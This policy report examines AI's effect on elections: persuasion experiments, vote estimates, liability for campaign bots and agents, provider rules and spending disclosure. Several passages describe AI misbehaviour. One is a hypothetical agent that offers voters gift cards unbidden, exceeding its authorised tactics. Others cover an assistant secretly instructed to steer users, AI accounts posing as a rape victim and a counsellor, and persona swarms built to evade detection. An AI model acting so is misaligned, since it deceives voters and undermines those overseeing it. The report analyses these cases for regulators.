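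Opinions and actions can also respond to different kinds of persuasion. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults, after a conversation with an AI, whether they would sign a real petition with their name and email address. Conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, mainly among people who already agreed with the petition. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and instructions to use facts were the least effective at getting people to sign.

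AI may therefore be more useful to campaigns for getting supporters to vote than for converting opponents. However, voting takes more effort than signing an online petition, and ordinary campaign texts have little effect on turnout. *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (Northeastern University, 2026) describes a national field experiment that researchers ran during the 2018 midterms, before AI could hold text conversations with voters.

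### Evidence from ordinary use

Participants in all the AI experiments above were paid to take part, whereas people who receive a campaign text are unpaid and can ignore it. The best evidence on people using a chatbot for their own purposes comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an AI assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the assistant to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, raising the subject only where it came up naturally.

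After eight weeks, these participants' views had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary). Part of the control group then had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject, which shifted their views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The researchers estimated that if the question had been on a ballot, the hidden campaign would have changed the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero.

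The assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten participants never saw it mentioned, although the researchers had added economics stories and suggested questions to prompt it. The rarity of these mentions explains only a small part of the gap between the altered assistant's effect and the open conversation's. For participants who did receive the argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The researchers suggest that a brief mention is much weaker than a sustained argument. Participants also rated the altered assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

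The experiment tests a provider that steers its own users, so it applies mainly to general-purpose chatbots. No published field experiment appears to have randomly assigned voters to a campaign's texting bot and then measured how they voted. The University of Virginia's *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026) describes a randomised trial of short AI conversations on WhatsApp during Brazil's October election, but the trial concerns trust in elections rather than support for candidates.

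The limited evidence on people's willingness to talk points the same way. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in Science, reports that 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI. That is 0.9 per cent, almost exactly the share of recipients who answered the bot in the Wisconsin court election.

The people who reply to a text also differ from those on a survey panel. Some are supporters, whom a bot doesn't need to persuade. Others are unusually interested in politics, and Velez and colleagues note that such people's opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

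### How voters react to learning that it is AI

Using AI at all may also hurt a campaign. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain in February and March 2026. Participants named an issue they cared about, then read a description of a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to talk. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or a chatbot would talk to them, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade.

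People judged chatbot outreach less acceptable, by just under 0.6 points on a seven-point scale in both countries. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it, by about half a point, and were more inclined to avoid the campaign in future, but they were no less willing to take part in the conversation. The study measured reactions to a description, so it cannot show whether a bot persuades less once people know it is a bot.

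*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) suggests that an AI may persuade people more when they know it is an AI. In its experiments, an AI argued against participants' opinions on everyday matters such as the best time of day to exercise. Some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, apparently because they thought a machine could not change its mind, and it persuaded them more. People may respond differently on political questions. If they don't, authorities could not rely on labels to make campaign bots less persuasive, and campaigns would still have a reason to hide the AI, because disclosing it would hurt their reputation.

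### An estimate from the vendors' figures

The 2.5 million texts and the reply rates that Vector Political reported to Javaid imply that roughly 12,500 to 50,000 people had a long exchange with the bot. The company's own count falls within that range, and 25,000 is a fair middle figure.

Suppose each conversation had a 3-point effect, slightly more than Lin and colleagues found in the United States, and 3 points meant that 3 in every 100 voters changed sides. Then 750 votes would change, or between 375 and 1,500 across the full range. If all these voters switched from the opponent, the gap between the two candidates would change by twice as many votes.

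The true number of votes gained is probably lower than 750. Vector Political's texts served several clients in different races, so no single candidate received all 750 votes. If opinions faded as they did in the British experiments, only about 300 would remain a month later. Some conversations were with people who already supported the candidate, and the rival campaign may have used its own bot. The number could be larger where voters know little about the choice. With the 10-point effect found on policy questions, it would be 2,500.

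About one text in a hundred led to a conversation, and about three conversations in a hundred changed a vote, so 10,000 texts produced roughly three votes. At that rate, the Wisconsin group, which texted 1.1 million people, would have gained about 300 votes, and a candidate who texted all 100,000 voters in a district once would gain about 30.

A few elections are that close. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000, and six votes decided a US House seat in Iowa in 2020. A campaign could gain six votes from about 20,000 texts. Margins this small are most common in local contests, but local campaigns have fewer people to text and so gain fewer votes. Ballot measures and primaries are more exposed to persuasion because voters cannot simply follow their party and more of them start undecided.

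### The sceptical case and the reply

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argue that people overestimate AI's influence on elections. Their main evidence comes from campaigns before generative AI. Kalla and Broockman combined 40 field experiments on American campaigns with nine of their own, and their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had no effect on whom people chose in general elections. An eight-month online advertising campaign aimed at 2 million persuadable voters had only small effects on turnout. Removing political advertisements from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election had no detectable effect on turnout or opinions of the candidates.

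Voters come to an election with loyalties formed over many years, and campaigns already compete for attention that most people don't want to give. Cheaper messages do not remove either obstacle. Simon and Altay add that the upheaval many commentators predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen. They also warn that alarm can lead to poor laws, reduce trust in elections and draw attention away from older problems such as voter suppression.

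Later experiments, in which AI was more persuasive than both advertisements and expert debaters, have weakened some of this argument, and Simon himself now accepts that AI persuades well. He still expects little change in elections, because getting people's attention is harder than persuading them.

Persuasion has also become cheaper. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) cites another research team's estimate that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. At those prices, 750 votes would cost about $36,000 to $56,000, a small sum for a Senate campaign. The same team found that traditional methods still work better at large scale.

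*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that campaigns would already be showing results if AI were as persuasive in practice as in experiments, and finds no sign of such results. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because campaigns hide their use of AI and hardly anyone has measured it. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) places AI between an average person and an average professional persuader. Linch doubts the most striking result in the study of expert humans, in which AI raised about three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers, because the donations were fractions of a pound.

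Linch also cites a case outside the laboratory, in which researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts did better at this than 98 per cent of the forum's users. The AI posed as invented people, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Visitors to that forum want an argument, so the case is weak evidence about ordinary voters, but it suggests that experiments with honest chatbots underestimate what a dishonest one could do.

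Sceptics are right that current campaign bots change few votes. Better models would not raise that number much, because it depends mainly on how many people reply to the bots.

### What this means for an authority's priorities

General-purpose chatbots reach more people than campaign bots. If a provider tried to steer 10 million voters and changed the votes of 1 per cent, it would shift 100,000 votes, far more than all known campaign bots could. The evidence for that 1 per cent is thin, and it comes from an issue on which opinions are easy to move. Politics is also a small part of what people ask chatbots about. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which elections and voting made up about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, and requests for advice on whom to vote for made up 0.01 per cent.

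False statements are a more immediate concern than changed votes. The British experiments averaged nearly one inaccurate claim per conversation. At that rate, 25,000 conversations would contain about 22,000 inaccurate claims, and the most persuasive settings would produce more than 160,000. Texting bots write less and work from campaign material, so they should make fewer, but the total could still far exceed the number of votes that change. A claim that breaks the law on false statements does so whether or not anyone believes it.

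An authority therefore has little reason to move many investigators from spending and donation cases to AI persuasion in 2026. But it has reason to find out how many conversations each bot holds in each race, which vendors already record. If one in ten texts led to a conversation instead of one in a hundred, the same 2.5 million texts would yield 7,500 votes instead of 750.

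## Who answers for what an AI agent does

If a campaign bot breaks a rule, the electoral authority can act only against a person or an organisation, so it has to connect the bot's act to one of them. This is usually easy for a leaflet, but it can be harder for an AI agent because the person who gave the instructions may never have seen the words that broke the law.

### Candidates who offered to hand decisions to an AI

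Officials in two countries have already rejected software as the responsible party. In 2024 Victor Miller filed to run for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and gave the name of VIC, a customised chatbot, for the ballot. CNN's *Mayor AI?* (2024) reported that he planned to let VIC make all the political decisions.

Wyoming's officials at first disagreed about whether an AI could run for mayor of Cheyenne. Chuck Gray, the Secretary of State, said it could not, but that the decision lay with the county clerk (KGAB, *Secretary Of State Says AI Candidate Can’t Run Under Wyoming Law*). Cheyenne's city clerk told Gray she considered the candidacy legitimate (Wolfson 2024, *Cheyenne City Clerk Says Artificial Intelligence Candidate For Mayor Is OK*). The county clerk, Debra Lee, settled the matter in July by naming Victor Miller as the candidate, since he was a registered voter and the AI program, VIC,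 was not (Laramie County 2024, *Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller*). Miller had called himself VIC's "meat avatar", and Lee used the phrase as evidence that he and the program were separate. He won 327 votes and came fourth of six (KOWB).

Miller tried again in 2026, applying for the Republican primary for the US Senate as "Victor". Gray's office rejected the application and asked him to confirm that he was a qualified elector. On 29 May a federal judge refused to intervene, finding that Miller was unlikely to win his case (Wyoming Secretary of State, *Secretary Gray Denies AI on the Ballot*, 2026). Miller's nephew Landon made the same pledge to obey the AI and got onto the list of candidates for a city council seat (McFarland, *Cheyenne Artificial Intelligence Candidate Sues For Spot On The Ballot*, 2026).

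Britain was more permissive about the candidate's name. Steve Endacott, who chairs the AI company Neural Voice, stood for Parliament in 2024 with a chatbot called AI Steve. The official result, UK Parliament's *Election for the constituency of Brighton Pavilion on 4 July 2024*, lists him as "AI, Steve", an independent with 179 votes. According to NDTV (2024), the election watchdog had said that Endacott would take the seat if he won.

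Both countries therefore treated the human as the candidate, with all of a candidate's duties. Neither stopped a candidate from promising to do whatever a program recommends. Endacott told NBC New York (2024) that he was "controlled by my co-pilot", and this was left to voters to judge.

### The possible bearers and the legal tests

Someone can be answerable for a breach they did not physically commit if they authorised the act, knew about it, controlled whoever did it, or failed to take reasonable care to prevent it.

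Under campaign law, a candidate's responsibility for what others do depends largely on whether the candidate authorised them to act, and countries define authorisation differently. US federal rules count someone as a candidate's agent only if the candidate gave them actual authority, whether express or implied. An agent here is a human or organisation acting for another, and the federal statute's definition of a "person" does not include software. British election courts define agents more broadly, so people whom a campaign entrusts with canvassing can count as the candidate's agents. The candidate can lose the seat over their offences, even offences the candidate had forbidden. The court may excuse the candidate if the offence was trivial and against orders, and the campaign took all reasonable steps to prevent it.

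| Possible bearer | What usually makes them answerable | What is uncertain with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate or election agent | Authorising the act; in Britain, also offences by people who canvass for them | Whether a court would treat software like a canvasser |
| Party | Authorising the act, or control over staff and money | Who is responsible when one party system serves many candidates |
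| Vendor | Knowingly taking part in the breach | Whether a careless set-up is enough |
| Provider | Knowledge of a specific misuse | How much it knows about any one customer |
| Third-party campaigner | Its own spending and publications | How much it controls a bot that a vendor runs |
| Anonymous operator | Its own acts and intentions | Who it is |

These links work reasonably well for rules on reporting and spending, many of which a campaign can break by accident. They work badly for offences that require intent, because courts do not recognise software as having intentions and the people involved may not have intended any wrongdoing.

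### The Federal Election Commission's 2024 rule

The clearest American statement on AI and responsibility came from the FEC, and it is narrow. In July 2023 Public Citizen asked the commission to make a rule that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation covers deceptive AI content, a request that drew more than 2,000 comments. On 19 September 2024 the commissioners declined to start a rulemaking and adopted an interpretive rule instead (FEC, *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence*, 2024). *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*, a note by the political consultants' association AAPC, reports that they refused the rulemaking by three votes to one with two abstentions and approved the interpretive rule by five to one.

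The FEC's *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024) describes the law as "technology neutral", meaning that it applies whether a person commits the fraud with AI or a forged signature. The statute forbids federal candidates and their agents from fraudulently posing as acting for another candidate or party in a way that damages that candidate or party. It also forbids anyone from fraudulently posing as acting for a candidate or party to raise money. People who join in such a scheme break the law only if they do so "willfully and knowingly".

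Neither prohibition covers a private citizen who clones a candidate's voice to damage that candidate, unless the citizen asks for money or is working for a rival candidate. The prohibitions also don't cover a campaign's own bot that misleads voters about its own candidate, because the bot is authorized to speak for the campaign. The interpretive rule is not binding, even on the commission.

Two Democratic commissioners, Lindenbaum and Broussard, welcomed the interpretive rule as an important bipartisan step in *Statement on Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 U.S.C. § 30124*. Public Citizen had already attacked the draft in *FEC's Spineless 'Compromise' Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*, arguing that the commission was avoiding a simple request. The rule removes one bad defence, that the statute predates AI, but it adds nothing on who is responsible when no human meant to deceive.

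Intent is hard to prove even when the person behind the AI is known. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted commissioning the calls imitating Biden in New Hampshire and said he had wanted to warn people about AI. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

### A campaign bot promises a policy the candidate never adopted

Suppose a voter asks a campaign's texting bot about student debt and the bot promises to cancel it, which the candidate has never proposed. The promise is easy to attribute to the campaign, which hired the vendor, supplied the material and let the bot speak in its name. In a similar case in 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its website chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds for bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own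 actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay.

A false promise about policy usually breaks no campaign rule. Neither British nor American law obliges candidates to keep their promises, and Britain's false-statement offence covers claims about a candidate's personal character or conduct. Bribery law would apply if the bot offered the voter money or a job in return for a vote. The US Supreme Court made roughly this distinction in *Brown v. Hartlage* (1982), when it protected a Kentucky candidate's public promise to serve for a lower salary.

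AI Steve shows how a system can give answers that voters take as the candidate's own views. It answered from a database of Endacott's policies, and where he had none, it searched the internet and pressed the voter to suggest one. When NBC asked about Brexit, it replied that carrying out the decision was "my responsibility", which a voter could reasonably have taken as Endacott's position. An authority can do little about such an answer except ask the campaign to correct it, and rivals can exploit it only if the voter kept a copy.

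### A vendor's bot gives the wrong voting date

Virginia and Britain have clear rules against misleading voters about the voting process, but both require intent. Virginia makes it a crime to knowingly give voters false information about the time or place of voting in order to impede them. Since 2022, British law has treated acts designed to deceive voters about how an election is run as undue influence. Neither offence covers a bot that misread an out-of-date web page, the kind of error McQue reported in general-purpose chatbots just before the midterms.

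American federal law is even harder to use. In 2016 Douglass Mackey posted images telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. Prosecutors charged him with conspiring to violate voting rights, and a jury convicted him in 2023. An appeals court overturned the verdict in July 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he knowingly joined an agreement with others. That requirement leaves a vendor with a faulty database at little risk.

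Negligence describes the vendor's failure better, but campaign law rarely imposes a duty of care on vendors. The campaign can sue the vendor if their contract required accuracy. A voter who stayed home would struggle to prove what a lost vote is worth.

If the campaign or vendor leaves the bot running after learning that the date is wrong, it can no longer plead ignorance, and a prosecutor can start to build a case on intent. An authority that finds such an error should therefore immediately send a dated written notice to the campaign, the vendor and the provider, even if it does not yet know who made the mistake.

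### A supporter runs 500 agents

If a supporter with no ties to the campaign sets up 500 AI agents to argue for a candidate online, the candidate is not responsible in most countries, because the candidate has not authorised the agents and usually cannot stop them. The supporter is answerable for any breach because he controls the agents and knows what they do.

It is less clear that the supporter has committed an offence. He counts as a third-party campaigner, but laws on third parties mainly regulate money, and running 500 agents may cost very little. An unauthorised British supporter can spend up to £700 promoting a parliamentary candidate in a constituency. US rules largely exempt individuals' unpaid political activity on the internet. If each agent poses as a different local voter, the supporter is deceiving people and probably breaking the platforms' terms. But the US federal ban on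 misrepresentation applies only if the agents ask for money in a campaign's name or he works for a rival.

Responsibility then depends on what the candidate knew and asked for. American law treats spending as a contribution to the candidate if it is done in cooperation with the campaign, or at its request or suggestion. A private message from the campaign manager giving the supporter a list of talking points and targets would probably be enough. But when the FEC wrote its coordination rules, it explained that this meant requests to a select audience, not appeals to the general public. A campaign could therefore publish a ready-made set of agent instructions on its website, invite everyone to use it and remain formally unconnected to what they do. Authorities would do well to settle whether this counts as coordination before 2028, because the method costs a campaign almost nothing.

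### An agent breaks a rule nobody told it to break

Suppose a campaign instructs an AI agent to raise turnout among its supporters and gives it a budget. The agent tries several messages, finds that people respond to gift cards, and offers one to everyone who votes. Federal law forbids offering to pay people to vote. The agent chose this tactic because it worked, and the campaign never asked for it.

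Criminal law has long held that someone who uses an unwitting helper, such as a child, to commit a crime is guilty of it. But the person behind the helper must have intended the crime, and here nobody did. Unless prosecutors can show that campaign staff expected the breach or deliberately avoided finding out, nobody is guilty of a crime, even though the act harmed someone.

Rules that do not depend on intent work better. The US law on automated calls and texts lets recipients claim damages for an unlawful message whatever the sender intended, and more if the breach was deliberate. Britain's rule on digital imprints falls in between. A promoter who omits the imprint commits an offence, but has a defence if they prove that the omission was beyond their control and that they took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Under such a rule, the outcome of the gift-card case would depend on whether the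 campaign barred payments in the agent's instructions, capped its spending and had somebody check what it did. The authority can examine all three if the campaign kept records.

Legislators are still mostly writing rules against deliberate deception. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) supports a bill in the US Congress that would ban "knowingly" distributing materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates. The bill would not cover the gift cards or the wrong voting date.

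The case is now plausible, though it was still rare in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes the company's first tests of whether its models can plan and run an influence operation (a covert effort to manipulate opinion) without human prompting. Its latest models refused nearly every task when safeguards were in place. Without them, two of the models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, completed more than half of the tasks, although Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction.

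### A network of fake personas with no traceable owner

The hardest case is the malicious AI swarm. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) define it as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared aim while varying their tone and content, adapt to how people respond, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. One operator could run thousands of such personas.

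Older networks were easier to expose because their accounts behaved alike, posting the same text at the same hours. Agents that vary their slang, pictures and timing weaken that evidence. Schroeder and colleagues also warn that a burst of genuine grassroots activity can look coordinated, so real people can be accused of being bots. They expect detection to make swarms riskier and more expensive to run, but not to stop them. Much of this is projection, and the human-run Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, which they take as the pre-AI comparison, had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

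Even perfect detection could show that 3,000 accounts are linked without showing who runs them. To punish anyone, the authority also needs payment records, server logs or a witness, often from abroad, and then proof of what the accused intended.

Benefiting from a swarm is a poor basis for holding a candidate responsible. In the Romanian election, a rival party's money seems to have helped Călin Georgescu. A rule based on benefit would also let a campaign sabotage an opponent by running an obvious swarm in his favour. Where there is no owner to hold responsible, the authority's only practical option is to ask platforms to remove the accounts. Schroeder and colleagues propose that academic groups, charities and international bodies pool evidence and publish verified reports, which national regulators could then use in their own cases.

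### What providers forbid

Companies that make AI models have written stricter rules on campaigning than most legislatures have. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* bars all users, not only official campaigns, from using its services to produce campaign messages at scale, automate outreach or decide which voters get which messages. It also forbids public-facing campaign chatbots. Individualised campaign messages break the rules even if a person reviews each one first. Campaigns may still use ChatGPT for research, data analysis, internal memos and speeches that a person will deliver.

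Under those terms, neither a Wisconsin-style texting bot nor the supporter's 500 agents could run on OpenAI's models. Anthropic is more permissive. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) replaced a ban on all campaign content with narrower bans on deceptive or disruptive uses and on voter targeting, after users complained that the old rule blocked legitimate research and political writing. In its April 2026 tests, the company treated creating campaign content as a legitimate request that its models should fulfil. A campaign that one provider turns away can therefore sometimes take the same work to another.

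Providers usually enforce their terms by cutting off access. OpenAI shut down VIC in 2024, and Miller then moved to a custom-made AI, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Secretary of state rejects AI from registering for U.S. Senate* (2026). In January 2024, OpenAI banned Delphi, a start-up that had built a bot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a political group supporting him. The Verge's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action* noted that the group reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* considers providers' terms hardly a sufficient deterrent, because providers cannot withdraw a model that a user has already downloaded.

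Enforcement is also uneven. A Washington Post analysis, quoted in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026), found 39 congressional candidates who had reported paying for OpenAI subscriptions. Candidates are allowed to subscribe but not to use the subscriptions for advertising, which two of them stated in official filings that they had done. The Post's reporters also asked ChatGPT for fundraising texts aimed at mothers. It wrote them in the summer and refused the same request about a month later. When they asked for an email soliciting donations for a named candidate, it complied and then refused on the same day.

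OpenAI opened a "war room" for the midterms to watch for misuse and for models acting in a rogue way (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI starts election 'war room' to monitor products during midterm races*). Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, for all causes, in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). By banning accounts, a provider can stop a system within minutes, faster than any authority can. But a ban does not show the authority who was behind the system, and a provider has no duty to treat rival campaigns equally. Electoral authorities would gain more from a provider's customer records than from its terms of use, but they will usually need a legal order to get the records.

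### Strict liability, a named human or a register

Legislators could close some of these gaps by making a campaign liable for any breach by a system it deploys, regardless of what the campaign knew. This strict liability would resolve the cases of the wrong voting date and the gift cards, and give campaigns a reason to test their bots and demand accuracy from vendors. British candidates already face something close to it for their human canvassers.

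The main objection to strict liability is that it punishes honest campaigns for errors they could not foresee, and invites sabotage. Nathan Rifkin warns that users can lead a bot into saying horrific things, and under this rule they could do so to get an opponent fined. American courts, which protect many false statements about politics, would very probably strike down strict liability for what a bot says. A defence for campaigns that took reasonable precautions meets most of the main objection, provided that the campaign has to prove it took them. Prison and disqualification should still require intent.

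A second option is to require that a named person approve the instructions of each persuasion system or AI agent, receive complaints about it and be able to switch it off. Britain's election agent is the obvious model. The electoral authority would know whom to notify if a system gave voters the wrong voting date, and it would be hard for a campaign and its vendor to blame each other while the system kept running.

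The named person may be blamed for a system they can't control. After the 2015 election in South Thanet, prosecutors charged the Conservative candidate, his election agent and a party official, Marion Little, over undeclared spending. The agent had signed the returns, but in 2019 the jury acquitted him and the candidate and convicted only Little. A junior staffer who signs for a bot that a vendor configures and a provider updates would be in much the same position as the agent. The law would have to require that the named person can stop the system, and hold the vendor liable for changes it makes without telling them.

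Registration would oblige operators to declare each system before using it, with its owner, vendor, underlying model and purpose. American phone carriers already require campaigns that send mass texts from ordinary ten-digit numbers to register and verify their identity first, so an authority trying to find out who is behind a texting bot can start with those records. A public register of AI systems would extend this requirement to web chat and social media. It would also make running an undeclared system an offence, with no need to prove what the operator intended.

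A register would miss swarm operators, because only honest campaigns would sign up. It also threatens anonymous speech, which the US Supreme Court protected in 1995 when it struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. Schroeder and colleagues raise the same concern about proving that account holders are human, since dissidents and whistleblowers may need to hide their names. They add that millions of people lack identity documents and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. A definition broad enough to catch every automated reply could also drive out lawful services, as the EU's advertising rules did with Google and Meta.

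Of the three measures, requiring a named human is the easiest to introduce, and it would work best alongside liability for campaigns that fail to take reasonable precautions. Registration makes sense only above a threshold, such as 1,000 conversations in one race, which would have covered the Wisconsin bot but exempted a hobbyist with a single chatbot. None of the three measures would identify the owner of a swarm.

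## Counting what AI campaigning costs

Once an authority knows who is responsible for an AI system, it can ask what the system cost. Spending limits, donation rules and public reporting all depend on that figure, but for AI it is often tiny, zero or hidden inside another bill.

### How a campaign accounts for its money

After a British parliamentary election, the candidate's election agent has 35 days to send a spending return to the returning officer, the official who runs the local vote. The agent lists each cost under a heading and attaches an invoice or receipt for every payment of £20 or more. Parties send their returns to the Electoral Commission. The Commission's *General election candidate spending and donation data published* reports that it also reviewed candidates' returns after the 2024 election and told the police, who enforce the rules for candidates, about possible breaches.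 Spotlight on Corruption counted 4,515 candidates that year, 37 per cent more than in 2019. The Representation of the People Bill, which ministers introduced in 2026, would make the Commission responsible for enforcing the candidate rules.

The spending headings predate AI. The form that Epping Forest District Council (2025) issues for elections to parish councils, the lowest tier of English local government, has lines for "Office costs (use of computers etc)", for phone, fax and internet, and for loudspeakers and rosettes, but none for software.

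American candidates for Congress report to the FEC at least every quarter in an election year. They must name each supplier they have paid more than $200 during the election cycle and briefly describe the purpose of the payments. FEC analysts read the reports and write to campaigns about gaps and errors.

Spending used to be a fair measure of how much a campaign did, because reaching voters took paper, postage, airtime and people. Volunteers were the main exception. Britain and the United States both leave unpaid work out of the accounts, partly because it is hard to price and partly because volunteering is a way of taking part in politics. If a bot replaces paid callers, reported spending falls while voters get as many calls as before. If it replaces volunteers, the accounts gain a small software fee, but the political participation is lost. If supporters run free tools, the accounts may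 show no spending, as Călin Georgescu's did in Romania.

### Six AI costs and how the rules treat them

Subscriptions are the easiest cost to classify. A campaign in either country must count what it pays for a chatbot or a transcription service. A British agent must also work out how much of an annual subscription falls within the regulated period before the vote, and whether it counts as administration or advertising. The cost of AI included in another product is harder to separate. The Democratic National Committee bars its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allows Google's Gemini, which an official told Axios works well with the committee's existing tools. An organisation whose office software includes a model may have no separate charge to report.

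Campaigns that build their own systems pay usage fees, which depend on how much text the model reads and writes. If a vendor runs the system, the vendor usually pays these fees and includes them in its price. The campaign's US spending report then shows only the vendor's name and a purpose such as "text messaging", since campaigns generally don't have to list their suppliers' suppliers. The limits of this practice are disputed. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) accuses two super PACs, American Mission and Think Big, of paying for goods and services through shell companies to hide what they were buying. (A super PAC is a political committee that can raise unlimited sums but cannot give money to candidates.) Both belong to a network that has raised more than $125 million from AI investors. The FEC had no quorum when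 it received the complaint in May, so it could not rule.

The Institute for Government explains that in Britain, candidates and third-party campaigners must count staff pay, but parties don't have to count the pay of people they employ directly. If a party's own engineers build a persuasion system, their salaries stay outside the party's spending limit, while the full price of the same system from a vendor counts towards it. Spotlight on Corruption (2026) wants Parliament to bring staff costs within the limits. It is also unclear how a party should divide the cost of one system among hundreds of candidates who use it to different degrees. In the United States, campaigns report the engineers' pay as payroll, with nothing to connect it to the tool. If a campaign then gives a copy of the tool to an allied candidate, the copy presumably has a market value, which that candidate would have to report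 as an in-kind donation, even though it costs nothing to make.

Donated computing or model access is also an in-kind donation, which federal law bars companies from making to a candidate's campaign. Super PACs may accept it but must report its value. An offer open to the public is not a donation, so campaigns don't have to report a free chatbot account. In 2018 the FEC went further and let Microsoft give campaigns extra account security for free, because the company offered it regardless of party and had commercial reasons to do so. A provider could make the same argument for free access to a model that writes campaign messages, but the FEC has not settled whether that argument would succeed.

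In Britain, a service that a candidate uses free or at a large discount counts towards the spending limit at its commercial value once the saving exceeds £50. The donor must be legally permitted, such as a company registered and trading in the UK, which rules out a provider based only in California. A parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Candidates* (2025) confirms that the candidate's election agent must declare the value but doesn't need an invoice. If the donation is access to an AI model, officials can check a doubtful value against the provider's public price list. That list may be an imprecise guide, because large customers negotiate discounts and prices can change a great deal within a year.

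Campaign accounts may leave out what supporters spend on running their own AI agents. British law exempts volunteers' time, and their computers if they bought them mainly for personal use. An AI subscription is neither time nor a computer, so it probably counts towards the £700 that a supporter can spend on a parliamentary candidate without authorisation. Supporters who campaign nationally must register only if they spend more than £10,000, according to the Electoral Commission's *First round of general election spending published*, and a large number of agents could run for much less. The American exemption for individuals' unpaid internet activity is wider, because it includes the software they use and applies even if they work with the campaign. The FEC wrote it in 2006 with bloggers in mind and has not decided whether the output of 500 agents is one person's unpaid activity.

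The last item is synthetic voters, the simulated people on whom campaigns test messages through companies such as Aaru. Parties spend about 15 per cent of their budgets on polling and research, according to an article published by the London School of Economics. Simulations resemble this research but may fall outside the legal heading, which covers research into how people intend to vote, because no voter takes part in them. Candidates' returns have no such heading. American rules treat poll results from an ally as an in-kind donation that loses half its value after 15 days and nearly all of it after 60, because opinions change. Even if the FEC decides that a simulation is a poll, a discount for age makes little sense, because an ally can rerun the simulation every morning at almost no cost.

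In the United States, a 2024 FEC opinion lets outside groups plan canvassing together with a candidate without treating the cost as a donation. Campaign Legal Center (2026) calls this a "massive loophole" and sued in May to overturn it. An outside group that pays for AI phone calls could try to use the opinion too. Federal rules cover phone banks that make more than 500 "substantially similar" calls in 30 days, and a group could argue that its bot's calls are not similar because the bot composes each conversation afresh. Parties don't need this argument, because in June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what they may spend in coordination with their candidates. *Advisory Opinion* (Hebdon, 2026) considers the ruling's effect on state law for Alaska's campaign finance regulator. British parties must still stay within their spending limits.

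### What campaigns have reported

American reports can be searched by supplier, so readers can see who has declared AI spending. The 39 congressional candidates who reported paying OpenAI would be only about 4 per cent of the major parties' nominees even if they had all won their primaries. The Washington Post analysis quoted by Slashdot also found payments to the company from around 30 political committees and parties. The Republican National Committee was the largest political customer, at roughly $9,700.

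Payments to other suppliers were similarly small. The Dallas Express' *Chatbots, Deepfakes, And Super PACs* (2026) found that Colin Allred's abandoned Senate campaign in Texas had spent $191.88 on the transcription service Otter.ai, and that a House candidate in Washington state had spent $220.70 on ChatGPT. According to Texas records, a pro-gambling committee had paid Anthropic $2,614. Allred's later House campaign put a chatbot for voters on its website, which matters far more to an authority than transcription does.

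Campaign professionals give a very different picture in surveys. In Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI*, 59 per cent said they used AI to draft copy and 53 per cent to make advertisements.

Much of this gap is innocent. A consultant who pays for one subscription may use it for a dozen clients and bill each for "consulting", and many people use free accounts. But campaigns also have reasons to keep AI out of their reports, since voters may think less of them for using it. Treasurers may also prefer a vague entry such as "software" because a precise one can reveal a breach of the provider's terms, as it did for the two candidates who declared that they had used OpenAI subscriptions for advertising.

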